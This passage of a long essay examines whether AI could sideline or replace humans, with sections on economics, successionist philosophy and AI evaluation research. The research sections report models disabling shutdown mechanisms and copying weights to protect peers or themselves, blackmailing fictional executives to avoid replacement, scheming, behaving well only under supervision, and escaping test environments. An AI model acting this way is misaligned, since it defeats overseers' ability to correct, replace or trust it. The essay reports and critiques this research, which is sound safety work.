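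Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make a country less democratic. One possible explanation is that many oil states were already autocratic when they found oil.

Norway is the best-known exception. It struck oil in 1969, more than half a century after all its adults had gained the vote. The government saves much of the revenue in a public fund, and Norwegians still pay high taxes. This suggests that a country with strong democratic institutions can keep them when it suddenly becomes rich. But Norway was a mild test, because it still needed its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a fully automated state wouldn't.

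Sidelined people aren't necessarily poor. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens generous benefits but little control over the government, while Equatorial Guinea has had large oil revenues and widespread poverty. Rulers who don't depend on their people have a lot of choice in how to treat them.

### Property, votes and loyal AIs

People might keep their influence by owning the machines. If everyone held shares in automated companies, they could live on profits instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that property and government payments could keep people comfortable for a time. They call this *relative disempowerment*, in which people remain well off while their share of economic power shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs.

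People could become richer and weaker at the same time. In an invented example, they own half of a fully automated economy and consume half of what their share produces, while companies that reinvest everything own the other half. At Binder's growth rates, people's holdings would double every 20 months and the companies' every year, so people would own a shrinking share of the economy.

| Year | People's holdings | Companies' holdings | People's share |
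|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 10 | 64 | 1,024 | 6% |

After ten years people own 64 times as much as they did at the start, but only 6% of the total. If the fast-growing companies had human shareholders who never took any money out, power would pass to those few people. But Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems might come to own themselves in practice, and then power would pass to machines.

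Votes could protect people who own nothing, because an elected government could tax robot companies to pay everyone a pension, as Moravec proposed. Retired people can already do well as voters without working, but they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the governments that pay their pensions depend on those workers. If nobody worked, a government that cancelled elections would face no strikes and lose no tax revenue, and with machine soldiers it wouldn't have to worry about a mutiny. Whether people kept the vote would then depend on the law, habit, and whoever controlled the machines.

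Kulveit and colleagues think that humans could be pushed aside even if every AI followed its designers' intentions. People might have loyal AIs that could invest their money, explain complicated laws and warn them of dangers they would have missed. But an AI loyal to a company would help it replace its workers, and a worker's own AI couldn't make their labour valuable again, however good its advice.

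Loyal AIs could help most by negotiating agreements. If millions of them foresaw the same bad outcome, they might agree on limits that their owners could never have worked out alone. This is a reasonable hope, and Kulveit and colleagues may underrate it, since their argument relies heavily on people failing to coordinate. But the companies and countries winning the race would still have to accept the limits.

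### From sidelining to elimination

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route in which AI takes over paid work and people can no longer afford basic needs. They could die as a result, even if no person or AI decided that they should.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen in an economy that looked rich. As in Moravec's free market, machines might price people out of land, energy and raw materials. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because humans would be a tiny share of their customers. People might have plenty of entertainment and some medicines but be unable to get food.

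The earlier example shows how quickly this might happen. Suppose people start out spending 10% of their income on renting the land that houses and feeds them. Nobody can make more land, so suppose rents rise in line with the whole economy. After five years, the same land takes 25% of their income. After ten years it takes 85%, because the economy has grown 544-fold and their income only 64-fold. A year later it takes 111%, and they can no longer afford it, even though their income could buy about 97 times as much of everything else as it did at the start.

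This is a warning that people's share could shrink, not a forecast. People who owned their land wouldn't pay rent, and they would gain from rising land prices unless they sold it or couldn't pay the taxes. Machines might build in deserts for years before they needed farmland. People could also use less land, or save more so that their share shrank more slowly. Many would resist violently before they starved, though they would have little chance against a state with machine soldiers.

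Governments could prevent these deaths fairly cheaply. In the eleventh year of the example, a tax of about 6% on the companies' output would bring rent back down to half of people's income. Laws reserving farmland for people would also work. But a government that no longer needed its citizens might not bother, and one that wanted to act might worry about falling behind its rivals. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a country two years ahead makes four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

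## How do present AI systems treat humans and one another?

The behaviour of present AI systems only weakly supports the assumption, made in talk of a successor population, that machines would side with one another. These systems tend to prefer AI-written text to text by people, and in staged tests they often stop their operators from shutting down other AIs. But when researchers put a human colleague's job at risk instead, the models protected the human about as often. How models treat people depends heavily on their training and the instructions in their prompts. In some tests, models have blackmailed fictional managers, but this behaviour almost disappeared when researchers removed the prompt lines stressing the goal's importance.

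### Would AIs act as one group?

One reason to expect AI systems to collude is that many are copies of the same model. A company trains a model once and then runs thousands of copies, all with the same *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model responds. If the copies all had the same goal, they could skip most of the work human conspirators must do to find allies, persuade them and guard against informers. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that groups of copies with a common goal could avoid many of the conflicts of interest that hamper human organisations.

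But identical weights don't guarantee a common goal. Suppose two copies of Omohundro's chess robot share a power supply that can run only one of them. If their goal is for their program to win games on either machine, one can give way to the other. But their interests conflict if each robot's goal is to win games itself. Similarly, two companies can already use copies of the same language model to haggle with each other over a price, and each copy will argue for its own side.

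The economist Robin Hanson expects many AIs with different owners and aims, with law and markets keeping order among them. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could prosper if robots applied the same law to humans as to each other. A robot that robbed people would then weaken the rules that protected it from other robots.

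That protection would fail if robots could apply one law to themselves and another to humans. American settlers in the nineteenth century upheld one another's land titles while taking land from Indigenous nations, and this did little damage to property law among the settlers. AIs could make a similar exception for humans if they gained by it and could agree on whom to exclude. So even AIs with rival owners might be dangerous as a group if they sided with one another because they were AIs. Researchers have looked for signs of this by checking whether AIs favour AI-written text and whether they protect other AIs.

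### A taste for AI-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, all written by people. Five language models wrote their own versions. Each model then chose between a human version and an AI version, for example by recommending one of two products. The researchers didn't tell the models who had written which text. They presented every pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever text comes first.

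The models might have picked the AI versions because those versions were better. To check this, 13 research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what, with six people judging each type of text.

| AI-written text | People who chose it over the human text | Models that chose it over the human text |
|---|---|---|
| Product description by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstract by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
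| Film summary by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product description by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstract by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summary by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The difference is very large for products, modest for papers, and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Laurito and colleagues worry that if companies let models choose suppliers or job applicants, people will have to pay for a good AI to write for them or lose out. More speculatively, if AI agents come to do much of the buying and selling, the same bias could gradually push humans out of the economy without any machine intending it.

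Thirteen people are too few to measure human taste precisely, and Laurito and colleagues call their human comparison preliminary. The models are also old by now. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, raised the more basic objection that the models may have favoured a certain style rather than AI authorship as such, since nobody had labelled the texts. Research by Wataoka and colleagues supports this, finding that models give higher marks to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

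If copies really were loyal to one another, each model should like its own writing best. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this using 21,828 choices from the original experiment. The analysis splits each result into parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here *y* is how often model *j* chose text by model *i* over the human text. μ is the overall average, *a* adjusts for how often all the models chose that writer's text, *b* adjusts for how often that judge chose AI text in general, and *e* is the remainder. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own writing and 0 otherwise, so γ measures any extra tendency to choose its own writing. When the same five models write and judge, γ is the average of the five self-judged results minus the average of the other twenty.

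For products, the models chose their own text over the human one 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, so the difference, γ, was 1.3 percentage points. Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways. The difference was at least as large in 29 of them, so 1.3 points could easily be due to chance. γ was −1.0 points for paper abstracts, 5.4 for films, and 1.9 across all three categories, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6 for the combined figure.

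The experiment was probably large enough to detect an overall preference of 3.4 points or more for a model's own text, but it could have missed a smaller one. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 41 points more often than people did. The models therefore shared a preference for AI prose but showed no detectable preference for their own. A 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues found a preference of about 15 points for a model's own text, but that text restated what the model already believed, so the model may have chosen it only because it matched those beliefs.

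These results are evidence against loyalty among copies. But if all models have the same preferences, a person selling to AIs who is rejected by one company's model can't expect better treatment from another's.

### Do models protect one another?

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models office tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another AI's shutdown. Each model worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the main version, it read a file about 47 rounds of trust games it had played with the other AI, its "peer". The file gave the peer a score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody asked the model to protect the peer.

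*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up, describes the tasks in detail. They include:

- marking 20 of the peer's answers, when company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below 80% and the answers deserve less than that
- doing the same marking with access to a settings file that can turn the shutdown rule off
- marking the peer and carrying out the shutdown, sometimes under supervision and sometimes not
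- moving files off a server that is about to close, but only those updated in 2025 or later, when the peer's weights date from 2024

Models sometimes inflate marks even when no shutdown is at stake, so the researchers subtracted how often each model did this from how often it inflated marks when a shutdown was at stake. A model that inflated marks in 50% of runs with a shutdown at stake and 20% without would score 30 points.

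All eight models protected peers in some of the tests. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the most extreme figures. Gemini 3 Flash turned off the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, sometimes arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. Models also protected peers after bad past dealings with them, though less often.

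Information about a peer also made most models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time with this information and 1% without it.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models did this. The models might have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, or applying an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. They might also have had a real preference for keeping AIs running.

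The setup could have encouraged some of this behavior, since the standard prompt included the line "You do not need permission to complete an assigned task", which could lead models to take steps nobody had requested. A careful employee might also move a huge and possibly irreplaceable file off a doomed server. Turning off a shutdown rule to save a failing product is much harder to excuse.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated the main tests on five of the models and confirmed that models protect their peers and usually protect trusted ones more, but 50 runs per test were too few to establish how often. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, they also got different results, possibly because Google had changed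 the model.

The replication then swapped the AI peer for a human employee who would lose their job after a bad mark. Across four models, the rates of protecting the human and the AI did not differ significantly. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that AIs are loyal to AIs as a group. The models seem lenient towards anyone they have worked with. The result also slightly supports Christiano's view that training on human writing could leave AIs with some concern for people. But a supervisor that breaks its instructions in order to protect colleagues is unreliable, whether those colleagues are human or AI.

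It is unclear whether more capable models will protect their peers more. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected peers less than smaller ones did. More reasoning time made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. When Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it nearly always identified the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification.

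The replication followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training, which changed the kind of misbehaviour more than the amount. The total rate barely changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but the part from copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the part from behaving well only under supervision rose from 0.7 to 5.0. If larger models changed in the same way, a developer who tested only for copied weights would think the problem was nearly solved.

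### What models say about people

Training a model on a small set of bad examples can make it express hostility toward humans. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Some of these answers claimed that AIs should enslave humans. In a later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, some models gave misaligned answers up to half the time.

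Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a security class, so the code alone was not the cause. The model apparently generalized from examples of an assistant secretly harming the person it was helping to behavior far beyond programming.

One explanation is that the model learns to play a villain. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside such models that is associated with morally dubious characters in their training text. A model became more hostile when they strengthened this pattern and less hostile when they weakened it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely fixed the problem. The talk of enslaving humans therefore looks more like a learned character than a settled plan. That is less reassuring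 if the model is running a power station, because it could then act as the villain would.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The original model's internal activity in response to a question could help predict how badly the retrained model would answer it, so its bad answers depended partly on what was already in the model before retraining. They also varied the pace of training to look for a version that learned the narrow task with less general harm, but found no convincing example.

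Thorstad argued that known training failures are far too mild to suggest that AI could disempower humanity. Emergent misalignment complicates his argument, because a narrow flaw in training affected what a model said about people in general. But the researchers deliberately chose harmful data, and most of the evidence concerns answers to questions rather than attempts to take control.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took a different approach and asked what models prefer. They presented pairs of outcomes, such as saving different groups of people, and made the model choose between them many times. They then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. In their model, the probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

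$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where μ is the average value the model puts on an outcome, σ is how much that value varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If A is worth 1 more than B on average and each σ is 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of more capable models better fitted a single set of values, and took this as a sign that models were developing coherent value systems. They also calculated how much models valued some lives relative to others. GPT-4o appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of certain people.

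These exchange rates are fragile, partly because the researchers assumed that the value of saving lives rises with the logarithm of the number saved, so each extra life adds less than the one before. As an invented example, suppose that saving *N* people is worth ln *N* to a model and saving *N* AIs is worth ln *N* − 2. One person is then worth about 7.4 AIs. If a change in wording shifts the answers moderately, raising the value of saving *N* AIs by 3 points to ln *N* + 1, one AI is worth about 2.7 people.

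In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent preferences changed with details of how the questions were presented. GPT-4o's ranking of lives from different countries, for example, depended heavily on whether the question forced it to pick a side or let it stay neutral. That test compared people with people, but a forced choice between a human and an AI has the same weakness, because it will produce an exchange rate between the two even if the model has no stable view.

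What models would let a robot do matters more for the successor scenario. Hundt and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked several language models whether various tasks were acceptable and feasible for a robot. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and all accepted taking away someone's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. One model approved of using a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

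This experiment tested what the models accepted in writing, and no robot actually took a person's wheelchair. The models were also smaller or older than those companies would use now. They failed by obeying, since a person had to suggest the harm first. A cruel owner could therefore use robots like these to hurt people even if the robots had no goal of replacing humans.

Hundt and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a robot program identified pictures of Black people as human less often than pictures of people of other races. A rule against harming humans, like the ones built into Moravec's automated companies, would protect only the people the machine recognised as human.

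### Blackmail and a life at stake

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's best-known test, examined models' actions rather than their stated opinions. Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of the email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was going to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

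In another scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models were willing to cancel it. Lynch and colleagues called this scenario extremely contrived. They had also put the damaging information in plain view and left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. They knew of no such behaviour in real use. Telling models not to endanger human safety reduced the misbehaviour but didn't eliminate it.

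A model might treat a setup like this as a thriller and write the obvious next scene. That could explain much of the blackmail, but it would hardly excuse a model that mistook a real emergency for fiction.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published research suggesting that earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve a goal. Kahn reports that without this language, the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses almost never write prompts like that.

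*SchemeArena* (2026) compared four setups with nothing added, with pressure on the model, with an explicit long-term goal, and with both a goal and pressure. Adding the goal produced a sharp rise in scheming, to the following rates:

| Model | Scheming rate with a long-term goal |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% |
| o1 | 74% |

Pressure added little once a model had a goal. Some scheming occurred even with nothing added.

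Both results fit Omohundro's argument that a machine with a goal has reason to resist anything that would stop it from reaching that goal. They are reassuring about a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but less so about a successor population, because machines that run mines and build factories would need to pursue goals for months or years. Ordinary business prompts contain no such goals today partly because companies still use AI for fairly short tasks.

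Strong language about goals can't explain everything, either. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts didn't stress the importance of the task, yet the models still protected their peers, even though this meant working against the task they had been given.

### What AI systems have done in the world

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on another company in July 2026, apparently to learn how a test was scoring them. This is stronger evidence than any office role-play that AIs can form a group nobody planned. But the agents all belonged to one company and stood to gain from the same information, so we can infer little from the attack about whether AIs with rival owners would unite. The agents also seem to have wanted to do well on a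 test, which is very different from wanting to get rid of people.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents escaping restricted test environments to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, ideally with outside researchers, to find out what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives.

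In these cases, too, agents ignored limits on how they were supposed to do a task. This resembles o1's persistence on a larger scale, and is equally weak evidence that AIs want to control the world. But an AI that ignores such limits could do a great deal of damage without being hostile to people, especially if it controlled machinery.

### From these models to a superintelligence

No experiment has tested an AI that could manage without people. Bostrom's hypothetical pi-calculating AI cooperates as long as it needs human help, so good behaviour by today's models doesn't show how a self-sufficient AI would behave. Bad behaviour may overstate the danger, because a model that blackmails a fictional executive over a line in its prompt may have no goal that would survive into a more capable successor, and developers can keep retraining it.

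Any trend is also hard to extrapolate. Larger Qwen models protected their peers less, while more reasoning made some models protect their peers more and others less. Even a clear trend would come from systems that people can still inspect, copy and switch off. A superintelligence might reflect on its goals and change how it pursued them, and Soares expects any concern for people to break down at that point.

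Tests will also become harder to interpret if models get better at recognising them. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was being tested. These statements may not reflect how the model actually interpreted the situation, but the difference is large. In the file-moving tests in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, agents in 16 runs found that the supposed weights were almost entirely zeros, and in two runs they found the script that faked the file's size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour, but a more capable AI with a reason to appear safe could use such clues to decide when to behave well.

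## Would replacement by machines be a loss, and could humans join the successors?

Replacement would be a loss for any living people it killed or pushed aside, however good the machines were. Successionists think a better future for minds in general could make up for that. Their argument depends on the machines being conscious, which nobody knows how to check. It also gives little reason to eliminate humans when humans could keep a small part of a very large universe. Some people hope to avoid the choice by joining the machines. So far, brain implants mostly help paralysed people communicate and use computers, and nobody can move a mind out of a brain.

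### Children and heirs

When Platt asked Moravec about humanity's demise, Moravec said robots would no more make humans extinct than a new generation of children makes its parents extinct. He expected robots to keep many human values because they would at first learn everything from people, and he thought they might even recreate dead humans in simulations. He also said the alternative, "the same old human soap opera", bored him.

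Machines that displaced humanity would differ from children, whose parents usually die of old age and not to make room for them. Most people who want heirs also already have human ones, and the machines would displace those heirs too.

Hanson's *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* argues that AIs are literally our descendants. It defines a descendant as any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to. Both genes and culture can produce this resemblance, and AIs are absorbing nearly all of human culture. Hanson adds that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals living alongside them but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. But by this definition a novel is also its author's descendant, and an AI that shares the planet with living people could be both a descendant and a rival. One reader replied that people care about particular people and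 about humanity, but seldom about descendants as such.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on training machines by reward, also compares AIs to children. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes him saying that people guide their children but let them grow into their own beings, and that AI will be no different. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable because nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

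In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Eric Dietrich made a moral case for replacing humans with machines. He blamed much human cruelty on evolution. For example, he said that having a stepfather is the best predictor that a child will be abused or killed, and he linked this to male langur monkeys, which kill infants fathered by the troop's previous leader. He thought education couldn't remove such tendencies. People should therefore build machines that have our art, science and best moral theories but no inherited urge to harm one another, and then "exit, stage left". He added that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species.

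Dietrich gave up on education and law too easily. Historians estimate that the murder rate in western Europe fell more than tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. His concern for wildlife is also hard to reconcile with a growing successor population. An industrial system that doubled every few years would probably do far more damage to other species than humans do, unless its machines chose to limit themselves.

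Today the best-known successionist is Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec used in 1994. In September 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, reports that he told the audience consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that carries its flame. If AI could carry the flame further and have kinds of experience that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

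### The argument in steps

These writers differ on a good deal, but they share an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. What matters morally is minds, not the species they belong to or the material they are made of.
2. Machines could have minds with more of what matters, such as happiness, understanding or kindness.
3. A world of such machines could therefore be better than a world of humans.

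Someone could accept this modest conclusion and still oppose every kind of succession that is likely to happen soon. Kulveit thinks successionists often slide from the easily defended claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable to the much bolder claim that whatever succession happens by default will be good. To recommend replacement, they would also have to show that the gain outweighs the harm to living people and that somebody has the right to make that exchange.

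The claim about species is the most persuasive part of the argument. Torturing kind, intelligent aliens would be wrong even though they weren't human. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. Samuel answers that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. By that reasoning, machines could also value only themselves, so it is an awkward defence for the weaker side. A better defence is that caring about every mind doesn't oblige anyone to make way for a superior one, just as parents can believe that all children matter equally without giving their own child's home to a cleverer child.

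Greater ability doesn't make a mind worth more, either. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) sets out the case for replacement, which he used to believe, and argues that there is no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines. That is probably true of strength, memory and engineering skill, but nobody thinks a grandmaster's life is worth more than a beginner's because the grandmaster plays better chess.

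### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a future with a thriving economy and highly advanced technology in which nobody feels anything, which he called a "Disneyland without children". He suggested it might come about if companies could buy separate pieces of software for planning, arithmetic and speech, and combine whichever ones did a job most cheaply. A complete mind that also enjoyed music would be an unnecessary expense, and the pieces that replaced it might have no experiences at all. By the successionists' own standard, a successor population like this would be worthless even if it built cities on a thousand planets.

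Dietrich simply asserts that his machines would be conscious. He believes the mind is a kind of computation, so the right program would have a mind. Platt reports that Moravec asked how anyone could prove a robot isn't conscious if it says it is and seems to be. That is a fair reply to someone who is certain machines can't feel, but people deciding whether to hand over the world to machines would need some evidence that they can feel.

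Moravec's best argument goes back to high school, when a fellow student told him that no machine could ever be truly human. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did exactly the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. The philosopher David Chalmers later developed a similar argument about consciousness. If experience faded during the replacement, the patient would still insist that colours looked as bright as ever, because every part would send the same signals as before. It is hard to believe that someone could be so wrong about their own mind.

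Even if this argument works, it covers only machines that closely copy the workings of a brain. Present AI systems don't, and machines designed to run mines and factories probably wouldn't either. Some scientists also reject the argument. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly.

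Asking the machines whether they are conscious won't help much, because language models learn from text by conscious people and can describe feelings whether or not they have any. Kulveit points out that what they say about themselves is also shaped by two opposing pressures, since chatbot characters that claim to be conscious can win users' sympathy and spread, while companies often instruct their models to deny it. Both pressures would act the same way whether or not a system felt anything.

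A successionist might reply that the gamble is worth taking even if the odds are poor, but weighing the odds this way gives a much stronger reason to wait. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the machines would be conscious, and that if they were, their future would be worth a thousand times as much as ours. On average, replacement would then be worth 300 times as much as staying human, despite a 70% chance of leaving nobody to enjoy anything. By Christiano's estimate, though, waiting a century would lose about one part in a hundred million of what the machines could reach. If a century of research raised the chance of conscious successors from 30% to just 31%, the expected value of the future would rise by about 3%, more than a million times the loss from waiting. This assumes that humans survive the century and still have the choice at the end of it.

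Consciousness wouldn't be enough either, since conscious machines might be miserable. Dietrich considers a milder worry, that machines raised on pure science would feel no awe. They would never have believed that thunder was Thor's hammer, so they might be good and dutiful but create no art and no profound science. He answers that unsolved problems in philosophy, such as why anything is conscious, would still fill them with wonder. Perhaps they would, though a machine could also conclude that a problem was insoluble and move on.

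### Could a better future make up for the loss?

If the machines were conscious and happy, whether that could make up for the loss of humanity would depend on how one compares populations made up of different individuals, which philosophers have disagreed about for decades. *Totalism* adds up everyone's wellbeing. *Critical-level theories* count a new life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above some minimum. *Person-affecting views* hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so most versions imply no moral reason to create extra happy beings.

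An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Eight billion people, each with a wellbeing of 80, could be replaced by a trillion machines. The machines would either be barely content, with a wellbeing of 1 each, or as happy as the people, with 80 each. The critical level is 5, and the totals are in billions.

| View | Keep the people | Replace them with barely content machines | Replace them with happy machines |
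|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 640 | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Critical level | 600 | −4,000 | 75,000 |
| Person-affecting | 640 | 0 | 0 |

Totalism supports replacement in both cases. In the middle column, this means preferring a huge population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one that is doing well, an implication the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The critical-level theory supports replacement only by the happy machines. A person-affecting view of this simple kind rejects both replacements, because the machines don't yet exist and so wouldn't miss anything if nobody built them.

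Many people would object to replacement even if they accepted the highest estimates of the total happiness it would produce. Most of us think a surgeon shouldn't kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, even though four more people would be alive afterwards. The humans who would be replaced are individuals with their own claims, and joy in another galaxy wouldn't compensate them.

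The table also leaves out a third choice, which is to have both humans and machines. Sparing Earth would deprive the machines of only a tiny share of what they could reach. If the galaxies could hold the trillion happy machines, killing eight billion people to make room for a few more would add almost nothing, even for a totalist. Moravec told Platt that a comet or an unstable Sun might one day destroy life on Earth, and that beings who had changed themselves radically could survive. That is a good reason to want some machine descendants as well as human ones.

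### Who may decide?

Platt asked Moravec about the rights of people who didn't want this kind of progress. "They'll get used to it," Moravec said. He added that nobody would force anything on them, because the robots would come through the free market, starting with a cleaning robot that people could buy or not. But someone who buys a cleaning robot hasn't agreed to human extinction, and the results would also affect people who never bought one.

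Kulveit sees a basic problem of legitimacy in replacing humanity. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He also thinks humans could become much wiser, individually or together. If a much wiser humanity decided after long reflection to hand over the world, that would be very different from drifting into it now.

The least objectionable form of replacement would be voluntary. If every adult freely chose not to have children, humanity would end without anyone being killed. Dietrich may have had something like this in mind, though he never explains how humanity would end. But some people would certainly refuse. Even a unanimous vote might mean little if machines had campaigned for it, because being able to persuade people doesn't mean they deserve to replace them. Kulveit notes that some chatbot characters running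 on OpenAI's GPT-4o had already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights.

Sutton would answer that consent hardly matters, because succession will happen anyway. Barnett and two colleagues have written that people can choose only whether to speed up the technological revolution themselves or wait for others to start it. But an inevitable event can still be bad, as each person's death is. Even if some kind of succession were certain, people's decisions could still affect when it happened and what happened to the humans.

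### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Samuel could attend Faggella's symposium on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that advise the US government. A researcher at an AI company cheerfully told her he was fine with humans not surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. A biologist preferred merging with AI, and said only a select group of people would make it through.

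Vox describes the view as highly influential, but the evidence for its influence is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Attending a symposium doesn't imply agreement, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, had come to argue that AI should remain a tool. Vox also cites friendly gestures towards effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "you cannot outaccelerate me" to Verdon, he was boasting about speed, not endorsing extinction.

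Musk's position has become less clear since his quarrel with Page. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That is a natural reading of the metaphor, though Musk didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards.

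Kulveit set out to explain why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as good. The resulting discomfort favours stories, such as successionism, in which the builders are heroes, history is on their side and the future turns out well. Successionism can also draw on older ideas, including guilt about what humans have done to nature, the fight against racism, and the belief that progress can't be stopped. Kulveit hopes that people who understand this will be more suspicious of a story that makes them the hero.

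Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that it was bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. He is right that a convenient belief can still be true. Kulveit's arguments about consent and human potential, which he put in an appendix, are a better reason to reject successionism than his account of why people find it attractive.

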